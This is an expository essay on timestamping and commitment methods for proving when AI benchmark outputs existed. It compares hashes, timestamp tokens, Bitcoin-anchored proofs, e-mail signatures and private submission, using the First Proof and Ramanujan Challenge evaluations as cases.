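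The remedy in both cases is a hash function without known collisions, such as SHA-256. It also processes its input in blocks, but its output is twice as long, so herding it by this method would take about 2^172 attempts. Finding an ordinary collision would take about 2^128. SHA-256 scrambles each block in 64 steps, and cryptographers test their attacks on versions with fewer steps. According to Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026), in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, researchers have found actual collisions for up to 36 steps. Their own attack on 39 steps would need work equivalent to about 2^98.7 runs of the function, and nobody has carried it out. They write that the full function still has a substantial margin, but the record for published attacks rose to 39 steps in 2026 after standing at 31 for more than a decade.

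Some of the companies that enter AI evaluations are also finding weaknesses in cryptography. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) links the two companies' findings to a warning from the US National Security Agency, and adds that the new US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. The security of a commitment depends on what its author could do on the day of publication, including with methods that nobody else knew. A participant who wants to remove doubt about this can publish a SHA3-256 hash of the same file next to the SHA-256 one. SHA-3 has a different internal design, and a cheat would need two documents that collide under both functions at once.

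A collision attack discovered years later does not invalidate an old commitment, because a cheater has to prepare the collision, or the merged states for herding, before publishing the hash. Someone who made an honest commitment and later wanted to replace the document would have to find a new file that matches the fixed hash. That is much harder, and nobody can do it in practice, even for MD5.

### Files that no longer match

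Honest participants are more likely to lose their evidence by mishandling files than through an attack on the hash function. The hash depends on every byte of the file, including parts that readers never see. Recompiling a LaTeX document usually gives the new PDF a different creation time and internal identifier, so the hash changes even though the pages look the same. The hash also changes if someone edits a PDF's title field or a text editor changes a file's line endings.

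MolTrust, a company that records the hashes of its documents on a blockchain, no longer has the file that matches one of them. The hash and its date are still on the blockchain, but the original build is listed as "not preserved (LaTeX non-determinism)". For a later document, the company switched to a build process that produces the same file every time. Keeping two copies of the original PDF would have been simpler. It also helps to download the file after publishing it and check the hash again, in case the website has altered it.

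A participant who finds a sign error after hashing a proof should still publish the original and put the correction in a separate file with its own hash and date, so that readers can judge how much changed. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* follows the same principle. Three statements in its sealed plan, including one that the document contains no results, were no longer true of the finished study. The paper reproduces all three unaltered, with a note about them.

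A hash also covers only an exact text, not the ideas in it. The forum post *some sha 256 hashes* (August 2026) gave the hash of a draft paper, and the writer then asked an online language model to comment on the draft. The writer wanted evidence in case the results later turned up as "AI generated". Another user objected, correctly, that the hash would not match a summary of the text, so nobody can use it to trace where the ideas went. The writer can still use it to show that the draft existed, but only by publishing that draft, because the more readable version planned for later would not match the hash.

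### OpenAI's First Proof submission

OpenAI's original PDF, titled *First Proof?*, is dated 13 February 2026. It is 67 pages long and contains attempts at all ten problems. OpenAI says it posted the PDF at 12:00 a.m. Pacific time on 14 February, one minute after the organisers released their solutions. The date on the title page doesn't prove that the PDF existed before then, since anyone can type any date there.

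OpenAI doesn't mention publishing a hash in advance in its account of the submission. If the company did post one, on X for example, anyone could check it against the 67-page file, and a match would show that the file existed before the release, provided the post was reliably dated before then. Without a hash, the only evidence for the timing is the one-minute gap and the contents of the document.

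Both times are exact only to the minute, so the real gap was between one second and just under two minutes. No person could have read ten research proofs and written 67 pages in response in that time, but this was a test of AI systems, and a fast model could have. Ten copies of the model could work on the ten problems at once, so the time needed depends on the longest attempt, which is 14 pages on problem 8. At roughly 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a page, a model would have to write about 120 tokens a second to finish it in two minutes.

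The rest would have been harder, because someone would have had to prepare and test a system that opened the official solutions the moment the key appeared, rewrote them to look independent, typeset the result and posted it without anyone reading it. The gap therefore makes casual copying practically impossible. The only remaining possibility is planned fraud, and there is no evidence of that.

The document's contents are also evidence against copying. Scientific American reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said on social media that six of the ten solutions "have a high chance of being correct". One of the six was the solution to problem 2, which OpenAI later withdrew. A company that had secretly worked from the official proofs would probably not have vouched in public for a faulty solution, even if it had planted some errors as cover.

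Problem 10 provides more direct evidence of independence. By Feng and colleagues' count, the official method takes time proportional to qnr per step, while the method in OpenAI's PDF takes time proportional to qr + n²r + nr². With n = r = 100 and q = 100,000, this comes to 12 million operations instead of a billion. A hurried paraphrase of the official solution would probably have kept its running time. This supports the independence of only one of the ten attempts.

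The gap can't rule out help received before the official release, whether from an earlier paper, another participant's post or a person at the company, and a hash from the evening of 13 February could not have ruled it out either. Hashes from earlier in the week would have narrowed the possibilities, since an attempt hashed on the third day cannot draw on a post from the fifth. They would also have let others check OpenAI's account of the week. James R. Lee said that the model solved problem 6 and then, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI could have published a hash of each proof on the day it was finished, and a final hash covering the whole set.

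On 20 February, OpenAI published a longer version, which The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes as an updated report. It still includes the withdrawn attempt at problem 2 and adds an appendix of prompts meant to simulate what staff had typed by hand during the test. Adding the appendix changed the file, so the longer version could not match a hash of the original even if every proof were identical. Claims about what OpenAI had on 14 February therefore have to rest on the 67-page PDF, and anyone citing the later version needs to compare the ten attempts in both versions line by line first.

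## Where the time in a timestamp comes from

A hash binds its author to the exact contents of a file, but it doesn't show when the file was made, because the same file gives the same hash in any year. So someone other than the author has to record when the hash or the file arrived. An evaluator who relies on that record needs to know who set the time, who could falsify it, how far off it can be, and whether an outsider could still check it years later.

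### Dates the author can set

A PDF stores its own creation and modification dates, and the operating system keeps dates for every file. All these dates come from the user's computer. Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* notes that changing the date stamp on a file is trivial. Someone can backdate a PDF to 12 February by setting the computer's clock back before exporting it, or by editing the date field afterwards.

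Git, the version-control program behind GitHub, stores two dates with each commit (a saved set of changes), one for when the author wrote the change and one for when somebody added it to the repository. The user can set both to any value. Each commit also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can insert a change partway through the history without altering every later hash. This protects the order of the commits but not their dates, because the owner can rebuild the history with new dates in a few seconds. The commit dates from Corneli's First Proof sprint therefore cannot prove when he wrote his drafts.

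Such dates can also be wrong when nobody has a motive to change them. The paper by Feng and colleagues has 25 February on its title page, but the preprint server arXiv stamped 24 February in the margin.

### Dates held by a platform

A website that hosts other people's material usually dates it by its own clock and has no stake in the result. On X, the number in a post's web address encodes the creation time to the millisecond, and only the company could falsify it. But the user can delete the post, or make it from a locked account and unlock the account later. A post from a locked account would still have the correct date, but the public could not have seen it at the time, which makes it easier for the user to hide other commitments.

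GitHub records when a user uploads commits, separately from the dates inside the commits. Its public feed shows only recent events, but an independent project called GH Archive saves the feed hour by hour. An evaluator who finds a commit dated 12 February can check GH Archive for an upload that day. If the repository was private at the time, there will be no public record.

arXiv lists the submission time of each version to the second, but it releases new papers in batches. A paper submitted on a Friday after 2 p.m. US Eastern time appears on Monday evening at the earliest. The First Proof deadline fell on a Friday night, so a participant could have submitted a paper that evening and had an outside date for it without showing it to rivals over the weekend. The participant would have had to trust arXiv with the text, and its moderators can hold a paper back for longer.

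Abouzaid and colleagues asked First Proof participants to share complete transcripts of their work with AI systems, if possible. Chatbot vendors let users publish a conversation under a link, and any date on that page comes from the vendor. OpenAI is an outside party when a mathematician reports a result obtained with ChatGPT, but when OpenAI reports a result from its own model, a transcript on its own server is no better evidence of the date than the company's statement.

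Web archives preserve pages that might later be deleted and provide a second record of the time. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine puts the capture time, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), into the address of every saved page, and anyone can ask it to save a public page. The archive could in principle alter its own records. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, the developer Peter Todd timestamped the archive's 750 million files so that not even the archive could change them unnoticed. Later captures need their own timestamps.

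### E-mail

An e-mail contains several timestamps. The sender's program writes the "Date" line, so the sender can put anything there. Each server that handles the message adds a "Received" line with its own time, and the line from the recipient's server is the most useful because the sender has no control over it. But the recipient can edit a saved copy, so these lines are good evidence only to people who trust the recipient.

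A DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) signature exposes later edits to an email. The sending server hashes the message body, including attachments, and signs that hash together with some of the header lines, normally including the date. The sender's domain publishes the key for checking the signature. A valid signature shows that the server signed this text with this date, but the date may still be wrong because it can come from the sender's own program. DKIM also has an optional field for the server's own signing time.

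In *Open Timestamps leveraging Bitcoin's security for all data*, Provoost and van Wirdum discuss e-mails sent between two Gmail addresses. Provoost accepts them as real because Google signed them, assuming that Google does not lie about timestamps. This is reasonable for two private users. But when an employee writes from a company address about the company's own result, the employer's server signs the e-mail. An evaluator then has to rely on the recipient's clock, as with the e-mail that Google DeepMind sent 52 minutes before the First Proof release.

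DKIM signatures also become harder to check over time. Domains replace their keys and stop publishing the old ones, so somebody has to save the public key along with the original message. Saving a forwarded copy is not enough, because forwarding creates a new message with a new signature. If an old private key leaks, anyone who has it can sign a backdated message.

### Timestamping authorities

A timestamping authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the usual procedure, which is better known as RFC 3161:

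1. The participant sends the authority the hash of a file, but not the file.
2. The authority adds the time from a clock it trusts.
3. It signs the hash and the time with a key reserved for this purpose, and returns the signed result, called a token.
4. The participant checks the signature and the hash, and stores the token with the file.

The token contains the hash, the name of the hash function, the time in UTC, a serial number and a code for the authority's policy. It can also give the accuracy of the clock. If the time is 07:07:00 and the accuracy is one second, the authority created the token no later than 07:07:01. The token does not identify the person who asked for it, which is another reason to put the participant's name in the file before hashing it.

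Anyone with the authority's certificate can check the token, even years later, but the check is reliable only if nobody has misused the authority's signing key. The authority can sign a false time as a favor, and anyone who steals the key can sign any time they choose. Adams and colleagues write that after such a theft, no token signed with that key can be trusted, because a forged token with last year's date looks the same as a real one. If the authority has kept a log of every token it issued, the forged ones will be missing from it. A participant can also get tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would need both keys.

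Retiring a key in the ordinary way does less damage. Tokens from before the retirement remain valid if the authority states why it revoked the certificate. If it gives no reason, the standard requires verifiers to reject those tokens too.

### Linked timestamps

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted dates that would hold up even if the timestamping service was dishonest. Their main idea was to link each certificate to the one before. The certificate for the nth request is

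Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), with Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here tₙ is the time, idₙ the client's number, yₙ the hash of the client's document, and H a hash function. The linking part, Lₙ, repeats the details of the previous request and includes a hash of that request's linking part, so every certificate depends on all the earlier ones. The service also tells each client who came next.

To help a client backdate a document to last Tuesday, the service would have to fit the document's hash into Tuesday's certificates. But other clients already hold the later certificates, which contain no trace of it. A sceptic can ask the next client for their certificate, then the client after that, and so on. The service can only cheat by inventing a chain of fake clients so long that the sceptic gives up checking.

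Printing a hash from the chain in a newspaper makes even this impractical, because a fake chain would have to lead to the printed value. The company Surety has used this method since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber with one of its hashes in the New York Times. A newspaper dates a hash only to the day. The chain can date documents more precisely if requests arrive often, since each document must fall between its neighbours. In a mailing-list post, May (1994) quotes the developers' plan to combine hashes at intervals of less than a minute and distribute the results widely.

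Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version without a central service, in which k other users, chosen at random using the document's hash, sign the time. If a tenth of all users are willing to lie, a forger has to try about 10ᵏ different hashes, or ten billion when k = 10, to get a group made up only of liars. A test with enough participants could run this scheme itself, and rivals would have little reason to sign a false date for one another.

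### Many documents in one Bitcoin transaction

OpenTimestamps, Todd's free timestamping service, uses the Bitcoin blockchain the way Surety uses a newspaper. Bitcoin stores transactions in blocks, each with a time and the hash of the previous block, and people all over the world keep copies. One transaction per document would be slow and expensive, so the service combines many hashes into one with a Merkle tree, in which every hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it.

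With four documents, the tree works like this:

1. Hash each document to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁‖h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃‖h₄), where ‖ means "followed by".
3. Hash the two results together to get the root, r = H(h₁₂‖h₃₄).
4. Put only r into a Bitcoin transaction.

The owner of the third document keeps the file and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂, and never needs to see the other three documents. To prove the date later, they hash the file to get h₃, combine it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combine h₁₂ with that to get r. If a single letter of the file had changed, the result would not match the root in the blockchain.

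Bayer, Haber and Stornetta suggested using such trees for timestamps, with the root printed in a newspaper, in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992). For N documents, each owner has to keep about log₂N hashes, which is two for four documents, 14 for ten thousand and 20 for a million.

An OpenTimestamps user gets a receipt within about a second, but the receipt is only a promise from the service's servers to put the hash into Bitcoin. *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps* (Todd, 2016) gives the example of a Git commit dated 00:10:20 whose Bitcoin timestamp is 01:07:08, almost 57 minutes later. When announcing the service, Todd told users to expect to wait a few hours. The user should then download the complete proof, which no longer depends on the servers. If the servers shut down before that, the user may lose the proof, but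 the servers cannot forge one.

The limits on multiple commitments are just as necessary here. Todd points out that someone in a dispute over an old chat could have timestamped two conflicting logs in advance.

### A margin of 52 minutes

Google DeepMind's e-mail went out at 07:07 UTC on 14 February, 52 minutes before the answers came out at 07:59. A timestamp that may be early by some amount can only prove a lead longer than that amount. A token accurate to one second could therefore prove the 52-minute lead, but a Bitcoin timestamp on its own could not, because it may be early by more than that.

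The waiting time alone could leave an honest participant unable to prove they were early. With the same delay as Todd's Git commit, a hash submitted at 07:07 would have received a Bitcoin time of 08:04, five minutes after the release.

Even when a hash gets into a block quickly, the block's time may be wrong. The miner who creates the block sets its time, which must be later than the median time of the previous 11 blocks and no more than two hours ahead of the clock on the computer checking the block. Blocks arrive about every ten minutes, so that median is normally about an hour old. A block's time can therefore be anywhere from about one hour in the past to two hours in the future, according to Bitcoin Stack Exchange.

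Older descriptions, including Bitcoin Wiki's *Block timestamp*, measure the two-hour limit from the median of the clocks on connected computers. Since version 27.0, Bitcoin Core, the main program for checking blocks, has used the computer's own clock instead. The change does not help against backdating. As *How accurate are the Bitcoin timestamps?* explains, the network can't just reject blocks with old times, because a computer can't tell a new block with a false time from an old block or one that took a long time to mine.

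Suppose a cheat reads the answers at 07:59, finishes a copied proof at 08:30, and gets its hash into a block at 08:40. The median time of the previous 11 blocks would be about 07:40, so a cooperative miner could date the block 07:45. Anyone who trusted that time would conclude that the proof existed 14 minutes before the answers were released.

Todd proposes a more cautious reading, which takes the latest time among the block with the hash and the next few blocks, and adds two hours for clock errors. A cheat would then need dishonest miners to create all of those blocks. If such miners controlled half of the network's computing power, the chance that they created seven blocks in a row would be 1 in 128. The developer Tom Harding objected that dishonest miners might secretly build a competing chain, giving them more than one attempt. Todd agreed that the calculation only covers miners who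 are unwilling to lose income on such an attack. Someone checking against the chain with the most computing work would ignore the blocks of a failed attack.

For a hash submitted at 07:07, a fast first block might arrive at 07:17 and the seventh at 08:17. Adding two hours gives 10:17, more than two hours after the release, so the cautious reading doesn't establish the 52-minute lead. If the participant had submitted the same hash a day earlier, the time would have been 10:17 on 13 February, almost 22 hours before the release, which leaves room for several hours of waiting. Todd thinks a block's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly accurate to within a day.

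A participant with little time left can get a token from a timestamping authority before the deadline, then use OpenTimestamps to date the file and the token together. If someone steals the authority's key in March, the Bitcoin record still shows that the token existed in February. This follows a method from Bayer and colleagues for extending the life of a timestamp. They correct a mistake in the 1991 paper by noting that the new timestamp has to cover the document as well as the old certificate. Otherwise, someone who later found a collision in the old hash function could swap the document. Using both systems does not help if the authority was dishonest from the start, so a second authority is still useful.

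### Time zones and deadlines

An accurate timestamp does not help much if nobody knows exactly when the deadline was. When Abouzaid and colleagues announced the questions, they promised to release the answers "on February 13, 2026" but gave no hour or time zone. Scientific American wrote "just before midnight on February 13", also without a time zone. A cautious participant in Paris relying only on the paper would have had to finish before 13 February began there, 33 hours before the actual release. But it was still 13 February somewhere on Earth until noon UTC on the 14th, four hours after the release.

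The local date can also make a valid output look late. Althofer and Wolz, who live in Germany, use Central European Time in their diary. An entry for 08:30 on 14 February would seem to miss a deadline of 13 February, although it would be 29 minutes before the release. A token from a timestamping authority always gives the time in UTC, so one created when Google DeepMind sent its e-mail would also have been dated 14 February.

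Organisers can prevent such confusion by giving the deadline in UTC to the second (here 2026-02-14 07:59:00 UTC) alongside the local time. They also need to say whether an output must be sent or received by then, since an e-mail sent at 07:58 may arrive at 08:01.

### The latest possible date

Haber and Stornetta point out that any amount of time can pass between finishing a document and having it timestamped, so the document may be a minute or ten years older than its timestamp.

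A timestamp doesn't show how long a file existed before it was stamped. This doesn't matter when a developer only has to show that an output came before the answers, but it does matter for a claim about speed. If a developer timestamps the question at noon and a proof at three o'clock, the system may have taken three hours, or the proof may have been on the developer's disk since the day before.

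Bayer and colleagues explain that a document can only be shown to be newer than a given moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. The hash of a recent Bitcoin block would work. The questions in First Proof also do this to some extent, since a proof that follows the exact wording of question 1 is probably no older than 5 February, unless its author saw the question early. But an unpredictable value only dates the file that contains it, since anyone can paste today's block hash into an old proof.

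### Comparison of the records

| Record | Who sets the time | Who could falsify it | Precision | Can a stranger check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF, file and Git commit dates | The author | The author | Irrelevant, since the author can choose any date | No |
| Social media post | The platform | The platform | A minute or better | While the post or an archived copy is online |
| GitHub upload record | GitHub | GitHub | Seconds | For public repositories, if someone saved the event |
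| arXiv submission | arXiv | arXiv | One second | Yes |
| Shared chatbot transcript | The AI vendor | The vendor, which may be reporting its own result | Depends on the vendor | While the link works |
| Web archive | The archive | The archive | Seconds | While the archive keeps the page |
| E-mail with DKIM signature | The sender's program or mail server | The sender's domain, and in some cases the sender | Seconds | With the original message and the saved public key |
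| RFC 3161 token | The timestamping authority | The authority, or a thief with its key | Often a second or better | Yes, with the authority's certificate |
| Linked timestamps | The service, within limits set by neighbouring requests | The service, by inventing a long chain | The gap between requests, or a day for a newspaper | With other clients' certificates or the printed hash |
| OpenTimestamps | Bitcoin miners | A miner, by about an hour; a dishonest majority, by more | Two or three hours, or a day to be safe | Yes, with the complete proof and a copy of the blockchain |

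## Sending outputs privately to the organisers before the deadline

A participant can also send the full outputs to the organisers before the release time and ask them to keep the files private. The recipient's server then dates the files, and the organisers can start reading straight away.

### When to submit privately

Private submission suits a developer who has finished in time but can't publish yet, as happened to Google DeepMind in First Proof. It also suits a test whose organisers want no solutions in circulation. A hash would protect the contents equally well, but organisers can't grade a hash or tell whether it represents a serious attempt. Organisers who hold the files also see every version a participant sends, which makes it harder to prepare several answers and reveal only the best one.

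The drawback is that the organisers can read participants' proofs before publishing their own. Sorani and colleagues report that someone with no higher education in mathematics sent the Ramanujan Challenge a simpler proof than the official one. Organisers should seal their answers before accepting entries, so that nobody can suspect them of borrowing. The contest's announcement, *The Ramanujan Challenge for AI* (2026), promises that the known proofs "will remain encrypted for a short initial period".

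### Aletheia's e-mail

Google DeepMind ran two versions of its agent, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, which used different base models. Both produced candidate solutions to the same six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10). Neither produced any for the other four, apart from one attempt at problem 3 that an automatic check rejected.

The team did not have the company's permission to publish before the organisers released their answers. At 11:07 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February, 52 minutes before the release, it e-mailed the solutions to the organisers with a draft of its report. It posted the solutions publicly at 9:27 a.m. on 18 February, in a thread on the discussion platform Zulip. According to Feng and colleagues, the lead organiser, Mohammed Abouzaid, confirmed in the same thread that the solutions had existed before the deadline.

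By the time of the public posting, the official proofs had been online for more than four days, long enough for a model to study and rewrite them. The posting alone therefore can't show that the answers came first, and the evidence for that is the e-mail and Abouzaid's confirmation.

The draft report contained a table of which solutions the team believed to be correct. It revised several of these verdicts after the release:

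| Problem | A, as e-mailed | A, later | B, as e-mailed | B, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Not yet read | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Not yet read | Misread the question |
| 7 | Incorrect | Critically flawed | "Incorrect?" | Correct |
| 8 | Correct | Inadequate | Correct | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Not yet read | Correct |
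| 10 | Incorrect | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The team later reversed three of the nine verdicts in the e-mail. According to the e-mailed verdicts, Aletheia had solved five problems. The published total of six includes problem 7, where the team had marked both attempts as wrong. The team could not check B's late proof in time and had guessed from experience that a proof of that complexity would fail.

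The proof of problem 7 still counts as early, because it doesn't matter when somebody discovers that a fixed text is correct. But only the e-mailed verdicts show how well the team could recognise its own correct solutions without seeing the official ones. Sending the verdicts with the solutions was good practice, since otherwise only the revised verdicts would have a date recorded by someone outside the team.

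### The mislabelled file and the missing one

For problem 10, the team gave Aletheia B's solution the file name FP10_A.pdf and left out Aletheia A's solution. It later corrected the name and added the missing file. Feng and colleagues call this a typo "in our submission", but they don't say whether they mean the e-mail, the public posting or both.

The wrong file name does little harm if the organisers received B's solution on 13 February, because renaming the file later changes neither its text nor its hash. B's solution was also the team's first choice for problem 10, so the total of six does not depend on the missing file.

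Whether A's solution can be shown to predate the official ones depends on where the mistake occurred. If the team left the file out of the public posting only, the organisers have had it since 13 February, and any of them could settle the matter by comparing their copy with the one now online. If the file was missing from the e-mail, Abouzaid's confirmation does not cover it, and the earliest date that anyone outside the team can confirm is later than the official solutions. The e-mailed table includes a verdict on A's attempt at problem 10, so somebody had apparently read an attempt before the deadline. The verdict was "Incorrect", which the team later attributed to a miscommunication between an expert and the lead author. It does not show that the attempt had the same text as the file added later.

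The file matters because it contains the method that is faster than the official one, an improvement a model could not have copied from the official proof. But unless an organiser confirms receiving the file, an evaluator should describe its date as the developer's own statement and credit problem 10 based on B's solution.

### The Ramanujan Challenge's public table

The Ramanujan Challenge accepted private submissions from 1 July to 1 August 2026. The organisers had unpublished proofs for eight of its ten problems, and the other two were open conjectures. One problem is to prove that a certain infinite continued fraction equals 6/(3 − π). Anyone can check such a formula numerically to thousands of digits, so only the proof has to stay secret.

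Participants uploaded their files to the challenge's website, and the Ramanujan Machine group added each upload to its public table of names, SHA-256 hashes and UTC times. The group also encouraged people to e-mail a copy. Participants who find their file's hash in the table can confirm that the group received that exact file. The times also matter because the group promised to credit proofs of the open conjectures in order of submission.

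The table has 163 entries under 34 names. The site evidently accepted any name, since one of them is "11". Two participants submitted 26 and 24 entries. There were ten problems and people sent in corrections, so these counts don't necessarily mean that the two were hedging. Sorani and colleagues found 39 older versions of later submissions and graded only the latest version of each.

Grading the latest version removes most of the benefit of sending many, but it also means that only the last upload's time counts. Suppose a participant uploads a correct proof on 5 July and a tidier version on 31 July. The graded proof is then dated 31 July, and by then it could have drawn on something another participant had posted. The participant can still show what they had on 5 July by publishing the older file.

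Two hashes appear twice in the table, which covers 161 different files. On 24 July, one participant uploaded two files, ten seconds apart, that they had already uploaded on 16 and 20 July. The earlier upload time applies to each file.

Thirty entries arrived on the last day, 12 of them in the ten minutes before the 23:59 deadline. One participant sent eight in less than seven minutes. Another uploaded one at 23:58:59, one second early if "23:59" means 23:59:00, and one more at 00:01:49 on 2 August. The table lists this late entry like all the others. The rules did not specify what would happen to late entries, and Sorani and colleagues do not say whether they graded this one.

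Whether those few minutes matter depends on when the official proofs came out. The website links to the proofs but does not give the time of their release. Its closing notice is dated 1 August, but entries closed at 2:59 a.m. on 2 August Haifa time, where the group is based, so the date does not show whether the late entry came before or after the proofs.

The request for secrecy also had a gap, because it covered only the time "before August 1", while the group accepted entries until the end of that day. For almost 24 hours, people could publish full proofs without going against the request while others were still working. Thirty entries arrived during this period. The group could have avoided the problem by ending the secrecy period and the submission period at the same time, stated to the second.

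### Results of the Ramanujan Challenge

Sorani and colleagues published the results on 25 November. They had received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and 1,079,380 lines of code. After they set aside the conjectures, the older versions and the entries that did not clearly belong to any problem, 137 submissions to the eight questions remained. Of these, 54 had a correct written proof, 30 had a partial one and 53 had major issues. The supporting code was correct in 25 submissions.

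Every question received at least two correct proofs, although the leading models at the start of July had failed on all the problems when given a single prompt. One of the two open conjectures now has a complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the other is still open.

Without the late entry, every question would still have at least one correct proof, because a single upload could answer several questions but supply at most one of the correct proofs for each. Concluding that participants solved all eight in time also requires assuming that the official proofs came out after entries closed and that the organisers did not count any late e-mails.

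The totals are harder to connect with the public table, because Sorani and colleagues count 228 submissions and the table has 163 entries. They sometimes entered one package under several problems, which may explain part of the difference. Participants may also have sent some entries only by e-mail. The paper does not reconcile the two numbers, so an outsider cannot check that every uploaded file is among the 228.

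Outsiders also can't use the table to date a particular correct proof. The organisers removed names from their verdicts and shuffled the order within each problem so nobody could match verdicts to entries. This protects participants from public embarrassment, which is reasonable when 53 of 137 written proofs had major issues. But if a participant says the organisers accepted their entry from 4 July, readers can't check the claim. The organisers could fix this by privately giving each participant a signed statement of the file's hash and the verdict, which the participant could then show to anyone.

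The table also can't show how much of the work an AI did. In 53 of the 137 graded submissions, the participants did not report which AI tools they had used. Sorani and colleagues believe these participants used AI but didn't mention it.

### What the public has to take on trust

Outsiders can read Abouzaid's statement about Google DeepMind's submission, but they cannot inspect the mailboxes that hold the e-mail itself. *First Proof Solutions and Comments*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, lists eleven organisers at about ten institutions. If the e-mail went to all of them, a false confirmation by one organiser would go unchallenged only if the other ten stayed silent, and losing one mailbox would not destroy the evidence. A developer who writes to a single organiser has neither safeguard.

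The recipient may also have an interest in the outcome. A well-known company's participation brings attention to a test, and some developers pay for the questions, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath. A more basic problem is that organisers usually know the answers. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the same group wrote most of the questions, knew the proofs, received the entries and organised the grading. A dishonest organiser could give a participant the reference answer in advance and later confirm, truthfully, that the participant's proof arrived before the deadline. Neither contest has given grounds to suspect this, but the organiser's confirmation cannot rule it out.

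Someone who doesn't know the answers, such as a clerk at a journal's office or university library, can receive the files just as well, because dating a file doesn't require understanding it. An organiser could still leak an answer, but the people who know the answers would not also control the evidence about timing.

The most serious weakness of private submission is that a developer can hide a poor result. After the official answers are released, it can compare its outputs with them before deciding whether to publish anything. If Aletheia had solved none of the problems, Google DeepMind could have published nothing, and the public might never have learned that it had entered.

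Publishing only high scores can substantially distort the results. Suppose ten developers submit privately to a test with ten problems, and each system has a 30% chance of solving any given problem. The average score is then 3. If developers publish only scores of 5 or more, each has about a 15% chance of publishing, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one does. The published scores average 5.4, so readers would overestimate the systems even if every developer had a valid receipt.

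### A procedure for private submission

Organisers and participants can deal with most of these problems at little cost:

1. Before the test, the organisers announce the deadline in UTC to the second, say that the time of arrival counts, and state what they will do with late entries. They also announce the date on which they will publish all submissions.
2. The participant writes a manifest, a list of every file with its problem number, the version of the system, its size and its SHA-256 hash. The list also names the problems for which there is no output.
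3. The participant gets a timestamp for the manifest from an outside authority, and sends the manifest and the files to at least two recipients, one of whom does not know the answers.
4. The recipient's server recomputes the hashes, reports any missing or altered file, and returns a signed receipt.
5. After the deadline but before releasing the reference answers, the organisers publish the number of submissions and the hash of each manifest.
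6. On the announced date, the organisers publish all the submissions, including the unsuccessful ones.

A manifest would probably have caught the mistake with problem 10. With two versions of Aletheia and six problems, there should have been 12 files. A program checking for all 12 names would have reported FP10_B.pdf as missing, and anyone looking into it would have found B's solution under the wrong name and A's missing. Even if nobody had looked before the deadline, the manifest would now show which files the organisers had received.

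The signed receipt contains the hash of the manifest, the number of files and the time of arrival. Before the test, the organisers publish the key for checking the signature, so anyone can later confirm that the receipt is genuine, and the organisers cannot deny that they received the files. They could still sign a false time, so the participant also needs the separate timestamp to show that the files existed by a given time.

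Organisers should issue the receipts automatically. Google DeepMind's e-mail arrived on a Saturday at 2:07 a.m. in New York and 8:07 a.m. in Paris, when a participant can't rely on someone answering within 52 minutes. In the Ramanujan Challenge, a person would have had to answer 12 uploads in the last ten minutes. If the organisers have no suitable server, one of them can reply with the hash of the manifest, and the e-mail signature on that reply serves as a weaker receipt.

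Publishing the list of manifest hashes before the answers prevents organisers from adding a late entry for a friend. This requires a short interval between the deadline and the release of the answers, perhaps an hour. First Proof had no interval because participants could work until the answers appeared. The organisers also need to say what they are counting. For example, if the 163 uploads contained the 228 solutions, saying so would let readers compare the public table with the results.

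Companies are most likely to object to the fixed publication date. A team without permission to publish a good result in February may find it even harder to get permission to publish a bad one in March, and a strict rule could keep such teams out of the test. To include them, organisers can let participants withdraw their files after the deadline. The organisers would keep the manifest's hash on the list, marked "withdrawn", but wouldn't have to name the company. If ten developers submit and only two publish, readers will still know that eight results are missing.

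## When to announce, and who confirms the result

A developer with a finished output also has to decide when to announce it publicly. The announcement can wait without weakening the claim if a reliable record already establishes the date of the output. Otherwise, the announcement has to serve as the timestamp.

### Before, at or after the release

Publishing the full output before the reference answers come out gives the strongest proof of timing, but it spoils the test for everyone still working. Even a short announcement can leak useful information. If a company says it has solved problem 6, rivals learn that a current system can do it and may put more computing power into that problem. If the problem is a yes-or-no question, announcing the answer tells them which side to try to prove. A company that wants early attention can safely publish a hash of its output and the number of problems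 it attempted.

Announcing at release no longer harms the other participants, and it leaves little time for copying. But nobody has had time to grade the work by then. OpenAI announced its First Proof attempts this way and later had to withdraw its claim about problem 2.

A developer who waits several days to announce can have experts check the output first, but needs a hash, token or receipt from before the solutions were released.

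The organisers care about the announcement date because they want the problems to stay unspoiled until the deadline and usually want somebody to check a result before it reaches the news. If people are competing too, the organisers also want the public to notice the human contestants. A developer mostly wants to be first, since the second company to reach a milestone gets much less coverage. A company that waits for a shared announcement date can lose that coverage if any rival announces earlier.

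### Four things to confirm

Outside confirmation can cover four separate facts:

1. **Receipt in time.** Somebody outside the company had the output before a stated moment.
2. **Identity of the files.** The published files are the ones that person received.
3. **Correctness.** The answers or proofs are right.
4. **Conditions of the run.** The stated model produced the output, with the stated tools, time and human help.

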